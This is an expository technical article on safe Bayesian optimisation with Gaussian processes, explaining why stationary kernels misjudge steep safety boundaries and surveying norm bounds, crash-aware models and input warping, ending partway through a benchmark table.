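# Non-stationary safety functions in Gaussian process models: stationary kernels, input warping and deep kernel learning

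## How a Gaussian process decides that an untried input is safe

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. From a few noisy measurements of an unknown function, it predicts the value at every untried input, with an error bar. In safe optimisation, an engineer tests a new machine setting only if the lower end of the error bar is above a safety threshold. The width of the bar depends on a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Most kernels in use assume that the function varies at the same rate everywhere, but many safety functions are nearly flat over the working range and drop steeply at a boundary. Researchers have tried to fix this mismatch by warping the inputs, letting the kernel change with location, and applying the kernel to features that a neural network learns, though the last method can produce error bars that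 are far too small.

### Testing one setting at a time

Tuning a robot controller is the usual example. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned two settings of a small quadrotor, one for how aggressively it follows a change in its target position and one for damping. They had no model of the manufacturer's on-board software, so they could only evaluate a pair of settings by flying the quadrotor with them. For each pair, they commanded a one-metre move, recorded five seconds of flight and computed a score. Some pairs in the search range were certain to crash the quadrotor, so the search started from a pair that flew badly but stably, and every later pair had to keep the score above a minimum.

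The safety function $f$ is unknown, and an input $x$ is safe when $f(x)$ is at or above a threshold $h$. A test at $x$ returns $f(x)$ plus some noise. In this quadrotor experiment the flight score was both the quantity to maximise and the safety function, but the two can differ. For example, a safety function might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem, in which every trial has to be safe, from ordinary constrained optimisation, in which only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint. Trials are also limited in number, often to a few tens, so the model has to use each one to learn about many untested inputs.

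### The posterior mean and variance

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, one per input, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ completely specify the process. The kernel gives the prior covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$.

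Suppose $n$ tests at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ returned the values $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between the tested inputs, and let $k_n(x)$ be the vector of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each tested one. Conditioning on the data then gives a Gaussian distribution for $f(x)$ with mean and variance

$$\mu_n(x)=k_n(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

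$$\sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(x).$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The posterior variance is the prior variance $k(x,x)$ minus a term for the information that the tests give about the value at $x$.

The observed values $y$ do not appear in the second formula. As long as the kernel's parameters stay fixed, the posterior variance depends on where the tests took place and not on what they returned, which Rasmussen and Williams point out is a property of the Gaussian distribution. This is awkward for safety. If two machines are tested at the same ten settings, and one returns ten nearly equal readings while the other's reading collapses at the tenth, the same kernel gives both machines identical error bars. The collapse changes the mean, but it can change the variance only if somebody refits the kernel.

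### Kernel, lengthscale and stationarity

The textbook kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_f$ sets the typical size of the function's values and $\ell$ is the lengthscale, roughly the distance one has to move before the function can change appreciably. At a separation of one lengthscale the correlation between two function values is 0.61, at two lengthscales 0.14, and at three about 0.01.

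This kernel is stationary: it depends only on the difference $x-x'$, so shifting both inputs by the same amount doesn't change its value. It remains stationary when each input dimension has its own lengthscale, as is common. The function may then vary faster along one axis than another, but each rate is the same throughout the domain. Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential, are also stationary. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale of 0.05 for both controller settings, in a search range 0.7 wide. In a non-stationary kernel, the correlations also depend on where the two inputs lie. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware and found that squared-exponential and Matérn kernels were the most common choices. They describe non-stationary kernels as promising but unusual.

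### The SafeOpt rule

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned these error bars into a procedure, SafeOpt, that most later work either uses or modifies. It needs a seed set $S_0$ of inputs that the user already knows to be safe, since without one there is nowhere to begin. Each round then starts with the posterior mean and standard deviation at every candidate input, from which the algorithm forms a lower bound $\mu_n(x)-\beta\sigma_n(x)$ and an upper bound $\mu_n(x)+\beta\sigma_n(x)$. The number $\beta$ sets how cautious the bounds are. An input enters the safe set when its lower bound reaches the threshold:

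$$S_n=S_0\cup\{x:\ \mu_n(x)-\beta\,\sigma_n(x)\ge h\}.$$

The algorithm then chooses which input in the safe set to test. It considers inputs whose upper bound is high enough that they could still be the best, and inputs near the set's edge where a good reading would add new inputs to the set. It picks whichever candidate has the widest error bar. The engineer runs that test and adds the result to the data, and the next round begins with a new posterior.

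The original algorithm used a Lipschitz constant, which caps how steeply the safety function can fall. It admitted a new input if some input already in the safe set had a lower bound high enough to stay above the safety threshold after the steepest possible fall over the distance between them. Sui and colleagues remarked that the error bars alone could determine which inputs to admit. Berkenkamp and colleagues adopted that version for their experiments, reasoning that a Lipschitz constant is hard to specify and that the kernel already encodes smoothness. This is the version given above, and in it only the kernel determines how far safety extends from a tested point.

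A small calculation shows how directly it does so. Take the squared-exponential kernel with $\sigma_f=1$, a threshold of zero, and a single noise-free test that returned a value $y>0$. At distance $d$ from the test the posterior mean is $y\,e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$ and the variance is $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. The lower bound stays above zero as far as

$$d=\ell\,\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+y^2/\beta^2\right)}.$$

With $y=1$ and $\beta=2$, this distance is 0.47 lengthscales. If $\ell$ doubles, the rule admits inputs up to twice as far away, based on the same single reading.

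Because the safe set grows outward from the seed, SafeOpt may never find the best safe input overall. It can't reach a good region on the far side of a wide unsafe one, and the theory guarantees only the best input that is safely reachable from the seed. Early results were still encouraging. In 30 flights, the quadrotor never tried a pair of settings below the safety floor. Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions, and it very rarely tested a point below the threshold, whereas a standard optimiser without the safety rule did so quite often. They drew those functions from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel to match the algorithm's assumptions, so the experiment checks the theory but gives little evidence about functions of other shapes.

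### Where beta comes from

Setting $\beta=2$ gives a 95 per cent interval for one input at one moment. A safe search needs bounds that hold at all inputs and in all rounds together, since a single failure anywhere can let an unsafe input into the set. The 95 per cent is also an average over functions drawn from the prior, but the engineer has one machine with one fixed safety function, and only the measurements are random.

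What the theory supplies is a frequentist bound: for a fixed unknown $f$, the distance between $f(x)$ and $\mu_n(x)$ is at most $\beta_n\sigma_n(x)$ for every $x$ and every $n$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first such bound, and the original SafeOpt analysis took it over, complete with a numerical factor of 300 that makes the error bars very wide. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a tighter one, which they derive from a 2012 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and which a computer can evaluate directly from the data:

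$$\beta_n=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K\right)+2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}.$$

The first term, $B$, is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the safety function and would remain even if the measurements were perfect. The second term accounts for noise. $R$ bounds how heavy the noise is, $\delta$ is the failure probability the user accepts, and the determinant grows with the information in the tests.

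RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every kernel generates one such space of functions. It contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different points, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,z_i)$, together with the limits of such sums. For a finite sum the norm is

$$\lVert f\rVert_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)}.$$

A function has a small norm if it varies gently relative to the kernel's lengthscale, and a large norm if representing it takes large weights of opposite sign packed close together. With the squared-exponential kernel and $\sigma_f=1$, a function that goes from $+1$ to $-1$ over one lengthscale must have a norm of at least 2.3. If it makes the same change over a tenth of a lengthscale, the minimum is 20. The norm depends on both the function and the kernel, so the same safety function can be simple under one kernel and very complex under another.

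In practice, hardly anybody computes $\beta$ this way. Most applications set it to a constant, usually 2 or 3, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on the quadrotor. To test this practice, Fiedler and colleagues built 100 functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and fitted a Gaussian process with the same kernel that had generated the functions. With $\beta=2$, the true function left the error bars somewhere for about 27 per cent of the data sets on average, though the rate varied enormously from one function to the next. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function. With $\beta=2$, 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe input. With $\beta$ from the formula and the correct norm, none did. When they used the formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too small, 1,338 runs did, although the permitted failure probability was one per cent. The formula's safety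 guarantee therefore requires a valid $B$, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases.

### Fitting the kernel to data

The lengthscale and the other kernel parameters have to come from somewhere too. The standard method picks the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data with the unknown function averaged out. For a Gaussian process its logarithm has a closed form:

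$$\log p(y\mid X)=-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(K+\lambda I)-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures data fit. The second is a complexity penalty, which depends on the kernel and the tested inputs but not on the observed values. Its determinant equals the one inside $\beta_n$ up to a factor that involves only $\lambda$ and $n$. The third term is a constant. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* explain that as the lengthscale grows, the model becomes less flexible, so the fit tends to get worse while the penalty shrinks. The maximum lies where these two effects balance. Williams's *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* gives the derivative of the expression with respect to each parameter, so a computer can find a maximum by gradient ascent instead of searching a grid. In deep kernel learning, the same objective also trains the weights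 of the neural network.

Rasmussen and Williams illustrate the balance with data they generated using a lengthscale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the lengthscale at 0.3 and refitted the other hyperparameters, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005. The fitted function then swung sharply between two neighbouring readings that differed only by noise, and its error bars widened rapidly away from the data. When they fixed the lengthscale at 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89 and the model attributed most of the real variation to measurement error. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either of these fits.

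That example had a fair number of points spread over the range. A safe search starts with one or two, close together in a region known to be harmless, and Stenger and colleagues warn that maximum-likelihood estimates from so few data can be poor. A common remedy is to add a prior that keeps the parameters in a plausible range. Berkenkamp and colleagues did not refit at all. They fixed the lengthscale before the first flight, from their own sense of how quickly performance changes with the settings. If the parameters change in response to data that they helped to select, the error bars may no longer contain the true function, and the guarantee behind $\beta$ no longer holds. Many later safe-optimisation studies have also fixed the lengthscale in advance, but a fixed value can also be wrong. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 application by Wischnewski and others, who reported safety violations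 caused by misspecified kernel parameters.

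## Why one lengthscale fails at a steep safety boundary

No single lengthscale suits a safety function that is flat over most of its range and drops steeply in one place, so guessing a better value doesn't solve the problem. A long lengthscale makes the SafeOpt rule admit unsafe inputs near the drop, while a short one makes it exclude most of the flat region, even though everything there is safe.

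### One reading next to a drop

Suppose the input $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and the true safety function equals 1 for $x < 0.25$ and $-1$ for $x \geq 0.25$. The threshold is 0, so the safe inputs are those below 0.25. The model has a squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and a lengthscale of 0.2. An engineer tests $x=0.20$ and gets a noise-free reading of 1.

Now take $x=0.26$, just past the drop. It lies 0.06 from the test, so the correlation is

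$$e^{-0.06^2/(2\cdot 0.2^2)}=0.956.$$

The posterior mean there is 0.956 times the reading, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-0.956^2}=0.293$. With $\beta=2$ the lower bound is

$$0.956-2\times 0.293=0.37,$$

which is above the threshold. The rule therefore admits an input whose true value is $-1$.

Setting $\beta=3$, the other common choice, lowers the bound to 0.08, and the rule still admits the input. The true value lies 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, so a drop this steep has almost no probability under the prior. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that many common kernels, including the squared exponential, encode Lipschitz-continuous functions with high probability. But the slopes that are plausible under the kernel depend on its lengthscale, and the true function here is far steeper than those slopes.

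With a lengthscale of 0.04, the correlation at $x=0.26$ falls to 0.325, the standard deviation rises to 0.946, and the lower bound is about $-1.57$. The rule now rejects the unsafe input, but it also rejects $x=0.15$, where the lower bound is $-1.32$, although the function has the same value there as at the tested input. The table shows the effect of this single reading under four lengthscales, with $\beta=2$.

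| Lengthscale | Lower bound at $x=0.26$ | Share of safe inputs admitted | Width of unsafe stretch admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.186 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 58% | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | −0.26 | 38% | none |
| 0.04 | −1.57 | 15% | none |

### Unsafe admission and needless caution

The table shows two kinds of error. Unsafe admission happens near the drop, and a single instance can wreck the machine. Needless caution happens in the flat region, where it uses up trials and may stop the search before it reaches a good setting. Because one lengthscale controls both errors, any change that reduces one increases the other.

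A lengthscale of 0.1 avoids the error only because the test happened to lie 0.05 from the drop. SafeOpt often tests near the edge of the safe set, so its tests gradually move towards the boundary. With the more cautious lengthscale of 0.04, the first reading extends the safe set to $x=0.219$. A test there also returns 1 and extends it to 0.243. A third test, at 0.243, returns 1 and raises the lower bound at $x=0.26$ to 0.57, which is higher than the long lengthscale gave after one test, so the short lengthscale delayed the error by just two tests. If the function really jumps and $\beta$ stays constant, any fixed lengthscale leads to the same error once a test is close enough to the jump.

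Measuring the drop does not fix the model either, as long as the lengthscale stays at 0.2. Suppose the machine survives a test at $x=0.26$ and the measured value is $-1$. The posterior mean now has to fall by 2 over a distance of 0.06, and a function this smooth can only fall that fast if it also climbs steeply as $x$ decreases away from the drop. At $x=0.03$, deep in the flat region, the mean is 4.1 and the standard deviation is 0.50. The lower bound there is 3.1 but the true value is 1, so fitting the drop has made the model overconfident where the function is constant.

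When a data set contains both a flat stretch and a drop, refitting the lengthscale by maximising the marginal likelihood gives a value between what the two parts need. The case of two noise-free readings and unit variance shows why. If both readings equal 1, the likelihood rises without limit as the lengthscale grows. If one is 1 and the other $-1$, the likelihood falls as the lengthscale grows, so the shortest available value fits best.

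A safe search makes this worse because all its readings come from the flat region until it crosses the boundary. Refitting to those readings increases the lengthscale just as the tests approach the drop. An engineer who refits after every trial may therefore be less protected than one who fixed a short lengthscale at the start.

*Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth, Cooper and Gramacy, 2024), a review of Gaussian processes that stand in for expensive computer simulations, gives an example in which a single fit shows both kinds of misfit. The one-dimensional test function varies strongly on the left and is linear on the right. The data contain no noise, but the model has to estimate a noise level, so it can treat real variation as measurement error. A stationary Gaussian process smooths away real variation on the left and reports too much variance on the right. Booth and colleagues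 also fitted a model whose noise level can change with location. Its mean was the same, and so just as oversmoothed, but its uncertainty on the linear part was more sensible. The experiment measures the quality of a fit and includes no safety rule, but a safe search using such a model would inherit both errors.

### How a steep drop enlarges the norm bound

So far $\beta$ has been a constant. The theory instead requires a $\beta$ that is at least $B$, an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, and a correct $B$ would have prevented the unsafe admission above. For most kernels the norm is hard to calculate by hand. The exponential kernel $e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$, the roughest of the commonly used Matérn kernels, is an exception. In one dimension its squared norm is

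$$\lVert f\rVert_k^2=\frac{\ell}{2}\int f'(x)^2\,dx+\frac{1}{2\ell}\int f(x)^2\,dx.$$

The first integral measures how steep the function is, and the second measures how large it is. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) gives the corresponding expression for any odd number of dimensions, up to constant factors. In higher dimensions, the expression also contains higher derivatives.

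If the function falls by 2 in a straight line over a width $w$, its slope there is $-2/w$ and the integral of the squared slope is $4/w$, so the drop adds $2\ell/w$ to the squared norm. With $\ell=0.2$ this is 4 for a width of 0.1, 40 for a width of 0.01 and 400 for a width of 0.001. A straight line minimises the slope term, so a curved drop of the same width adds more. As $w$ shrinks to zero and the drop becomes a jump, the term grows without limit. The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) states that every function in this kernel's space has a first derivative, in a generalised sense that allows corners, whose square has a finite integral. A function with a jump has no such derivative, so no finite $B$ is valid for it.

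The drop widens the confidence bounds at every input, not just where it occurs, because $B$ multiplies the standard deviation everywhere. Consider two safety functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The first equals 1 throughout. The second equals 1 up to 0.25, falls to $-1$ over a width of 0.01, and stays there. On a finite interval, the formula adds half the squared function value at each end, which gives squared norms of 3.5 and 43.5. The smallest valid $B$ therefore rises from 1.9 to 6.6.

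With noise-free readings and this kernel, a test that returns 1 makes neighbouring inputs safe up to a distance of

$$d=\frac{\ell}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{B^2}\right).$$

Each new test at the edge of the safe set extends it by 0.025 for the level function and by 0.0023 for the function with the drop. This distance stays the same from test to test because the exponential kernel's predictions beyond the outermost test depend only on that test's reading. Extending the safe set leftwards from $x=0.20$ to $x=0$ therefore takes 8 tests if the function is level and 88 if it drops, even though the search moves away from the drop, through a region where the two functions are identical. Tuning on real hardware often allows only a few tens of trials, so the second search would not finish.

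The squared-exponential kernel is even more restrictive. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space contains only infinitely differentiable functions, which rules out even the straight-line drop because of its two corners. *Non-intrusive modal decomposition of transport-dominated data* (2026) reports that an oscillating component raises the squared-exponential norm exponentially in its frequency, but raises the norm of the Matérn-3/2 kernel, a smoother relative of the exponential kernel, only polynomially.

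With a lengthscale of 0.2, a function that takes the values 1, 1, $-1$ and $-1$ at $x=0.15$, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 has a norm of at least 3.0 under the exponential kernel and at least 102 under the squared-exponential kernel. The drop from 1 to $-1$ between the middle two inputs accounts for only 8 of the 102. Most of the rest comes from requiring the function to be level on both sides of the drop, as many safety functions are.

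Switching to the exponential kernel does not remove the trade-off. With $\beta=2$ and a lengthscale of 0.2, a reading of 1 extends the safe set by 0.022, compared with 0.094 for the squared exponential. The model is more cautious everywhere, but the third consecutive test at the right-hand edge still extends the safe set past 0.25.

An engineer who doesn't know how steep the drop is can set $B$ too low or too high. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, searches tested unsafe inputs when $B$ was too low. They add that with a very conservative (high) $B$, the algorithm can get stuck with nothing new to test. They recommend that safety should not depend on knowing this bound where any failure is unacceptable. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long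 as their safety depends on such a bound. It proposes a method that needs only a limit on the slope.

Other work tries to learn the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) includes a toy problem in which SafeOpt is too conservative in one run and samples unsafely in another, while an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data explores the range safely. The algorithm in *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm, but treats it as a local quantity so that a rough region does not make the algorithm overly cautious in a smooth one. However, readings from a flat region give no information about a drop outside it, so an estimate made before the search reaches the boundary must rely on a further assumption about the function there.

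### A rocket booster at the speed of sound

A well-studied example is the Langley Glide-Back Booster, a reusable rocket booster that NASA was developing largely with computer models. Gramacy and Lee (2008), in *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments*, used a simulation that takes the vehicle's speed, angle of attack and sideslip angle during re-entry and returns six quantities, including lift. A plot of lift against speed and angle of attack shows a ridge at Mach 1, the speed of sound. Airflow behaves quite differently below and above that speed, and Gramacy and Lee write that the transition may be non-differentiable or even discontinuous.

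Each run took 5 to 20 hours on a high-end workstation, so the researchers wanted to place runs where they would learn most. A stationary Gaussian process is poorly suited to choosing those runs because it has the same covariance structure on both sides of Mach 1 and, under its variance formula, its error bars do not respond locally to the simulated outputs. Gramacy and Lee call this limitation "unacceptable" for the booster. They split the input space into regions and gave each one its own Gaussian process.

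The simulation in the same study is deterministic in principle, but its solver starts from random values and sometimes restarts, so two almost identical inputs can fail to converge to the same answer. A large difference between neighbouring runs may therefore come from the solver or from a real edge. Booth and colleagues, who also discuss the booster, warn that a model can't distinguish signal from noise while the noise level is unknown, and recommend repeating runs at the same inputs to tell them apart. A model that treats an edge as noise will smooth over it, which in a safety problem leads it to accept unsafe inputs as safe.

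The booster shows that steep boundaries occur in real engineering functions and that stationary models describe them badly. It doesn't involve safe exploration, because crossing Mach 1 in a simulation damages nothing, and researchers can put as many runs on the far side as their computing resources allow. Booth and colleagues stress that even a flexible model will not reveal changing behaviour without enough data in the right places, and that concentrating data across an abrupt boundary helps. A safe search can collect data only on the safe side of the boundary.

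### Crashes that return no reading

In the worked example, a test past the drop returned $-1$. But a test in which a robot falls over often returns nothing useful, because the experiment ends early or the recorded data are corrupt. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation, where a success gives a measured constraint value but a failure shows only that the robot failed.

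Neither standard model suits such data. Ordinary Gaussian process regression needs a number for every trial. A Gaussian process classifier, which predicts success or failure, uses only labels and so discards the margin by which a successful trial met the constraint. Users often work around this by giving each failure a made-up penalty. This is a poor choice for a stationary kernel because a large penalty next to a good reading creates an artificial cliff that distorts the fit.

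Marco and colleagues instead combine both kinds of data in one Gaussian process, which they call Gaussian process for classified regression, or GPCR. Their constraint value has to stay below a limit. Turned round to match a safety function $f$ that has to stay at or above a threshold $h$, the probability of each outcome, up to a constant, is

$$p(y,\text{success}\mid f)=H(f-h)\,\mathcal N(y;f,\sigma^2),\qquad p(\text{failure}\mid f)=H(h-f),$$

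where $H$ is 1 for arguments of zero or more and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal N$ is the usual Gaussian noise distribution. A success with reading $y$ pulls the function towards $y$ and rules out values below the threshold. A failure rules out values above the threshold and leaves all those below it equally likely, so nobody has to invent a number for how bad the crash was.

The step functions make the exact posterior non-Gaussian. Marco and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian by expectation propagation, an iterative method that matches means and variances. The predicted chance of success at an input is $\Phi((\mu-h)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the approximate posterior mean and standard deviation, and $h$ is the threshold. The threshold need not be known beforehand, because the model estimates it together with the lengthscale,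 requiring every successful reading to lie on the safe side.

They tried this on Solo, a small four-legged robot, tuning four controller gains to make it jump as high as possible. A higher jump needs more current, but if the motors together draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut all the motors down, and the robot crashes on landing. The 50 trials included ten failures, in a corner of the search range where the position gains were high. The best jump reached 0.78 metres, against 0.65 metres after earlier manual tuning. Its gains were close to those that failed, and it drew about 104 amperes, only 7 per cent below the model's estimated limit of 112.34 amperes. Errors near a boundary matter a great deal if the best settings tend to lie there.

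GPCR was able to use a stationary Matérn kernel because total current is plausibly a smooth function of the gains, even though the outcome changes abruptly from a good jump to a crash. The model represents that abrupt change in the rule that connects current to outcome, so the kernel does not have to. Where engineers can measure a smooth quantity that leads to failure, modelling that quantity may avoid the need for a steep safety function. This helps less if the quantity shows no sign of failure before the drop.

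The method also learns from crashes, and Marco and colleagues restrict it to settings where failure is undesirable but not catastrophic. In simulated benchmarks with two, six and ten dimensions, 79, 69 and 78 per cent of its trials were safe, compared with roughly 70, 64 and 50 per cent for methods that used invented penalties. In the two-dimensional benchmark, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials but never left the safe region where it started. The constraint in these benchmarks is a product of sine waves and is smooth everywhere, so they do not test how SafeOpt behaves at a sharp edge.

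When no crash is acceptable, one option is to interrupt a trial that is going wrong. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) monitors the robot's state during each experiment and switches to a backup controller if the state reaches the border of the region known to be recoverable. SafeOpt assumes that a trial cannot be stopped once it has begun, so a setting wrongly classed as safe leads straight to failure, whereas GoSafe may still prevent the failure. However, GoSafe uses the same kind of error bars to learn which states are recoverable, and its guarantee assumes Lipschitz-continuous constraints with a bounded RKHS norm, so a steep enough boundary can invalidate the backup as well.

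### Evidence from safe-exploration experiments

There is little direct evidence that stationary models cause violations at sharp edges. Much of the theoretical work excludes such edges by assumption. For example, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes safety without prior knowledge as impossible because the safety function could be discontinuous. It then assumes that the function has a bounded norm and a Lipschitz constant.

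*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) argues most explicitly that earlier Gaussian process methods cannot handle steep changes in safety, such as those caused by the presence of another vehicle or a pedestrian in driving. Its method lets the agent observe features of nearby places before entering them. In the first of two experiments, an agent moved around a 25-by-25 grid. Each cell's safety depended on five randomly generated features, so adjacent cells could differ sharply. An agent that moved at random took 49 unsafe actions on average.

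The agent took no unsafe actions with either Gaussian process, but it reached a near-optimal policy only with the one that used the five features, not with the one that used only its position. The stationary model of position was therefore too cautious, whereas the argument would lead us to expect it to allow unsafe actions. The second experiment had hazards with abrupt edges, but Wachi and colleagues compared their method there only with deep reinforcement learning algorithms, not with a Gaussian process.

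*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) ran SafeOpt with a misspecified kernel bandwidth and with values of the norm bound $B$ above and below the true norm, and counted safety violations. Its proposed alternative, which adjusts its caution according to the violations observed, kept the violation rate below the user's target whatever the assumed bandwidth. In one experiment that target was 30 per cent of trials, far too high for a machine that a single failure can destroy. The study used a single wrong bandwidth for the whole range, so it does not isolate the effect of a lengthscale that should have changed with location. Neither do the 2019 violations that Wischnewski and others traced to misspecified kernel parameters.

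The case against a single lengthscale therefore rests more on calculation and poor fits to functions such as the booster's lift than on recorded accidents. The calculation is hard to dispute because it follows from the posterior formulas alone. It is much less certain how often real safety functions are steep enough for it to matter, and the quadrotor that completed 30 flights without a violation used a single stationary kernel. New methods still rely on one. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) uses a squared-exponential kernel with one width for all states and permits a set probability of reaching an unsafe state.

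## Input warping: changing the coordinates so that a stationary kernel fits

People who tune a learning rate often search on a logarithmic scale, because going from 0.001 to 0.01 tends to matter about as much as going from 0.01 to 0.1. Input warping generalises this habit. A function $w$ maps each input to a new coordinate, and an ordinary stationary kernel $k$ measures distances there:

$$k_w(x,x')=k\big(w(x),w(x')\big).$$

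The steeper $w$ is, the farther apart it moves neighbouring inputs and the less correlated their function values become. For a safety function with one steep drop, a good warp would therefore stretch the inputs around the drop and compress them where the function is level.

The new kernel is valid because its matrix for any set of inputs is the old kernel's matrix for the warped inputs. *TagBO* (2026) proves that a Gaussian process over the new coordinates is also one over the original inputs if the warp is fixed. The usual formulas for the posterior mean and variance then apply, with $w(x)$ in place of $x$. Near an input $x$, a kernel with a one-dimensional warp acts like a stationary kernel with lengthscale $\ell/w'(x)$, where $w'(x)$ is the slope of the warp.

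### Spatial deformation

Input warping comes from environmental statistics. In 1992 Paul Sampson and Peter Guttorp published a model for quantities such as rainfall, where the correlation between two places depends on mountains and coasts as well as distance. They assumed the map could be deformed so that correlation depended only on distance in the new map. If $g$ is the deformation, the correlation between places $x$ and $x'$ is $\rho(\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert)$, where $\rho$ is a stationary correlation function.

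*Nonstationary Spatial Modeling, with Emphasis on Process Convolution and Covariate-Driven Approaches* (2016) describes how they fitted the deformation in two steps. They first used multidimensional scaling, a method that turns a table of dissimilarities into a map, to place the measuring stations so that weakly correlated ones lay far apart. They then used a thin-plate spline, a smooth interpolating surface, to extend the map to the places between stations. The procedure did not measure how uncertain the map was.

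Later versions put a prior on the deformation and sampled from its posterior. Sampson, Damian and Guttorp (2001), in *Advances in Modeling and Inference for Environmental Processes with Nonstationary Spatial Covariance*, fitted such a model to ten-day rainfall totals at 36 stations in southern France. The fitted map contracts the area just west of the mouth of the Rhône, where rainfall is strongly correlated, and correlation reaches furthest along the direction of the Cévennes mountains. They also withheld some stations and predicted their rainfall. A withheld station in the densely monitored north-east had a less uncertain deformed position and more accurate predictions than one on the coast.

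Each rainfall station reported many times, so the statisticians could estimate the correlation between two stations directly from their records. In a safe search, an engineer has one machine and usually one reading per setting, and so has to infer the correlations from the shape of a single function. Sampson and colleagues say that the model can in principle handle data without repeated readings, but their method uses them.

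A deformation can also fold, mapping two different inputs to the same point. *deform* (2023) calls this "intuitively undesirable" and describes later methods that penalise folding or make it less likely. Folding would be dangerous in a safe search because the model would treat the two inputs as one, so a safe reading at the first would also certify the second as safe.

Warping a stationary kernel $k$ changes the correlations but not the prior variance, since $k_w(x,x)=k(w(x),w(x))$ is the same for every $x$. *Variance Modeling for Nonstationary Spatial Processes with Temporal Replications* (Sampson and Guttorp, 2003) therefore adds a second random process to let the variance vary by location.

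### A Beta curve for each input

Snoek, Swersky and colleagues (2014), in *Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-Stationary Functions*, made warping practical for tuning problems with many inputs. They rescale every input to run from 0 to 1 and warp each one separately with the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution:

$$w_{a,b}(x)=\frac{\int_0^x u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}\,du}{\int_0^1 u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}\,du}.$$

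The curve rises from 0 to 1, so it never maps two different inputs to the same value. Its two positive shape parameters, $a$ and $b$, can make it look logarithmic, exponential or S-shaped. When $a=b=1$, the curve is a straight line and the warp leaves the inputs unchanged.

The shape parameters $a$ and $b$ get log-normal priors. In the experiments, $\log a$ and $\log b$ had mean 0 and variance 0.75, which centres the prior on no warping. A user who expects a particular shape can shift the prior towards it. For example, a mean of 2 for both logarithms favours S-shaped curves that expand the middle of the range.

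Snoek and colleagues average predictions over many warps instead of picking a single best one. They draw the shape parameters and the other kernel parameters from their posterior by slice sampling, a Markov chain method. The variance of the averaged prediction is the average of the variances under the individual draws plus the variance of the predicted means across draws. The second term depends on the measured values, so the error bars can change in response to a surprising value, which they cannot do when the kernel is fixed.

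The tests were optimisation problems without a safety constraint. The table compares the same Gaussian process software with and without warping on five benchmarks, each with ten runs. It gives the mean and standard deviation of the best value found, and the number of evaluations in brackets. Lower values are better.

| Benchmark | Without warping | With warping |
|---|---|---|
| Branin function (minimum 0.398) | 0.398 ± 0.00 (200) | 0.398 ± 0.00 (40) |
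| Hartmann function, six inputs (minimum −3.322) | −3.133 ± 0.41 (200) | −3.3166 ± 0.02 (100) |
| Logistic regression | 7.3 ± 0.2 (100) | 6.88 ± 0.0 (40) |
| Topic model | 1272.6 ± 10.3 (50) | 1266.2 ± 0.1 (50) |
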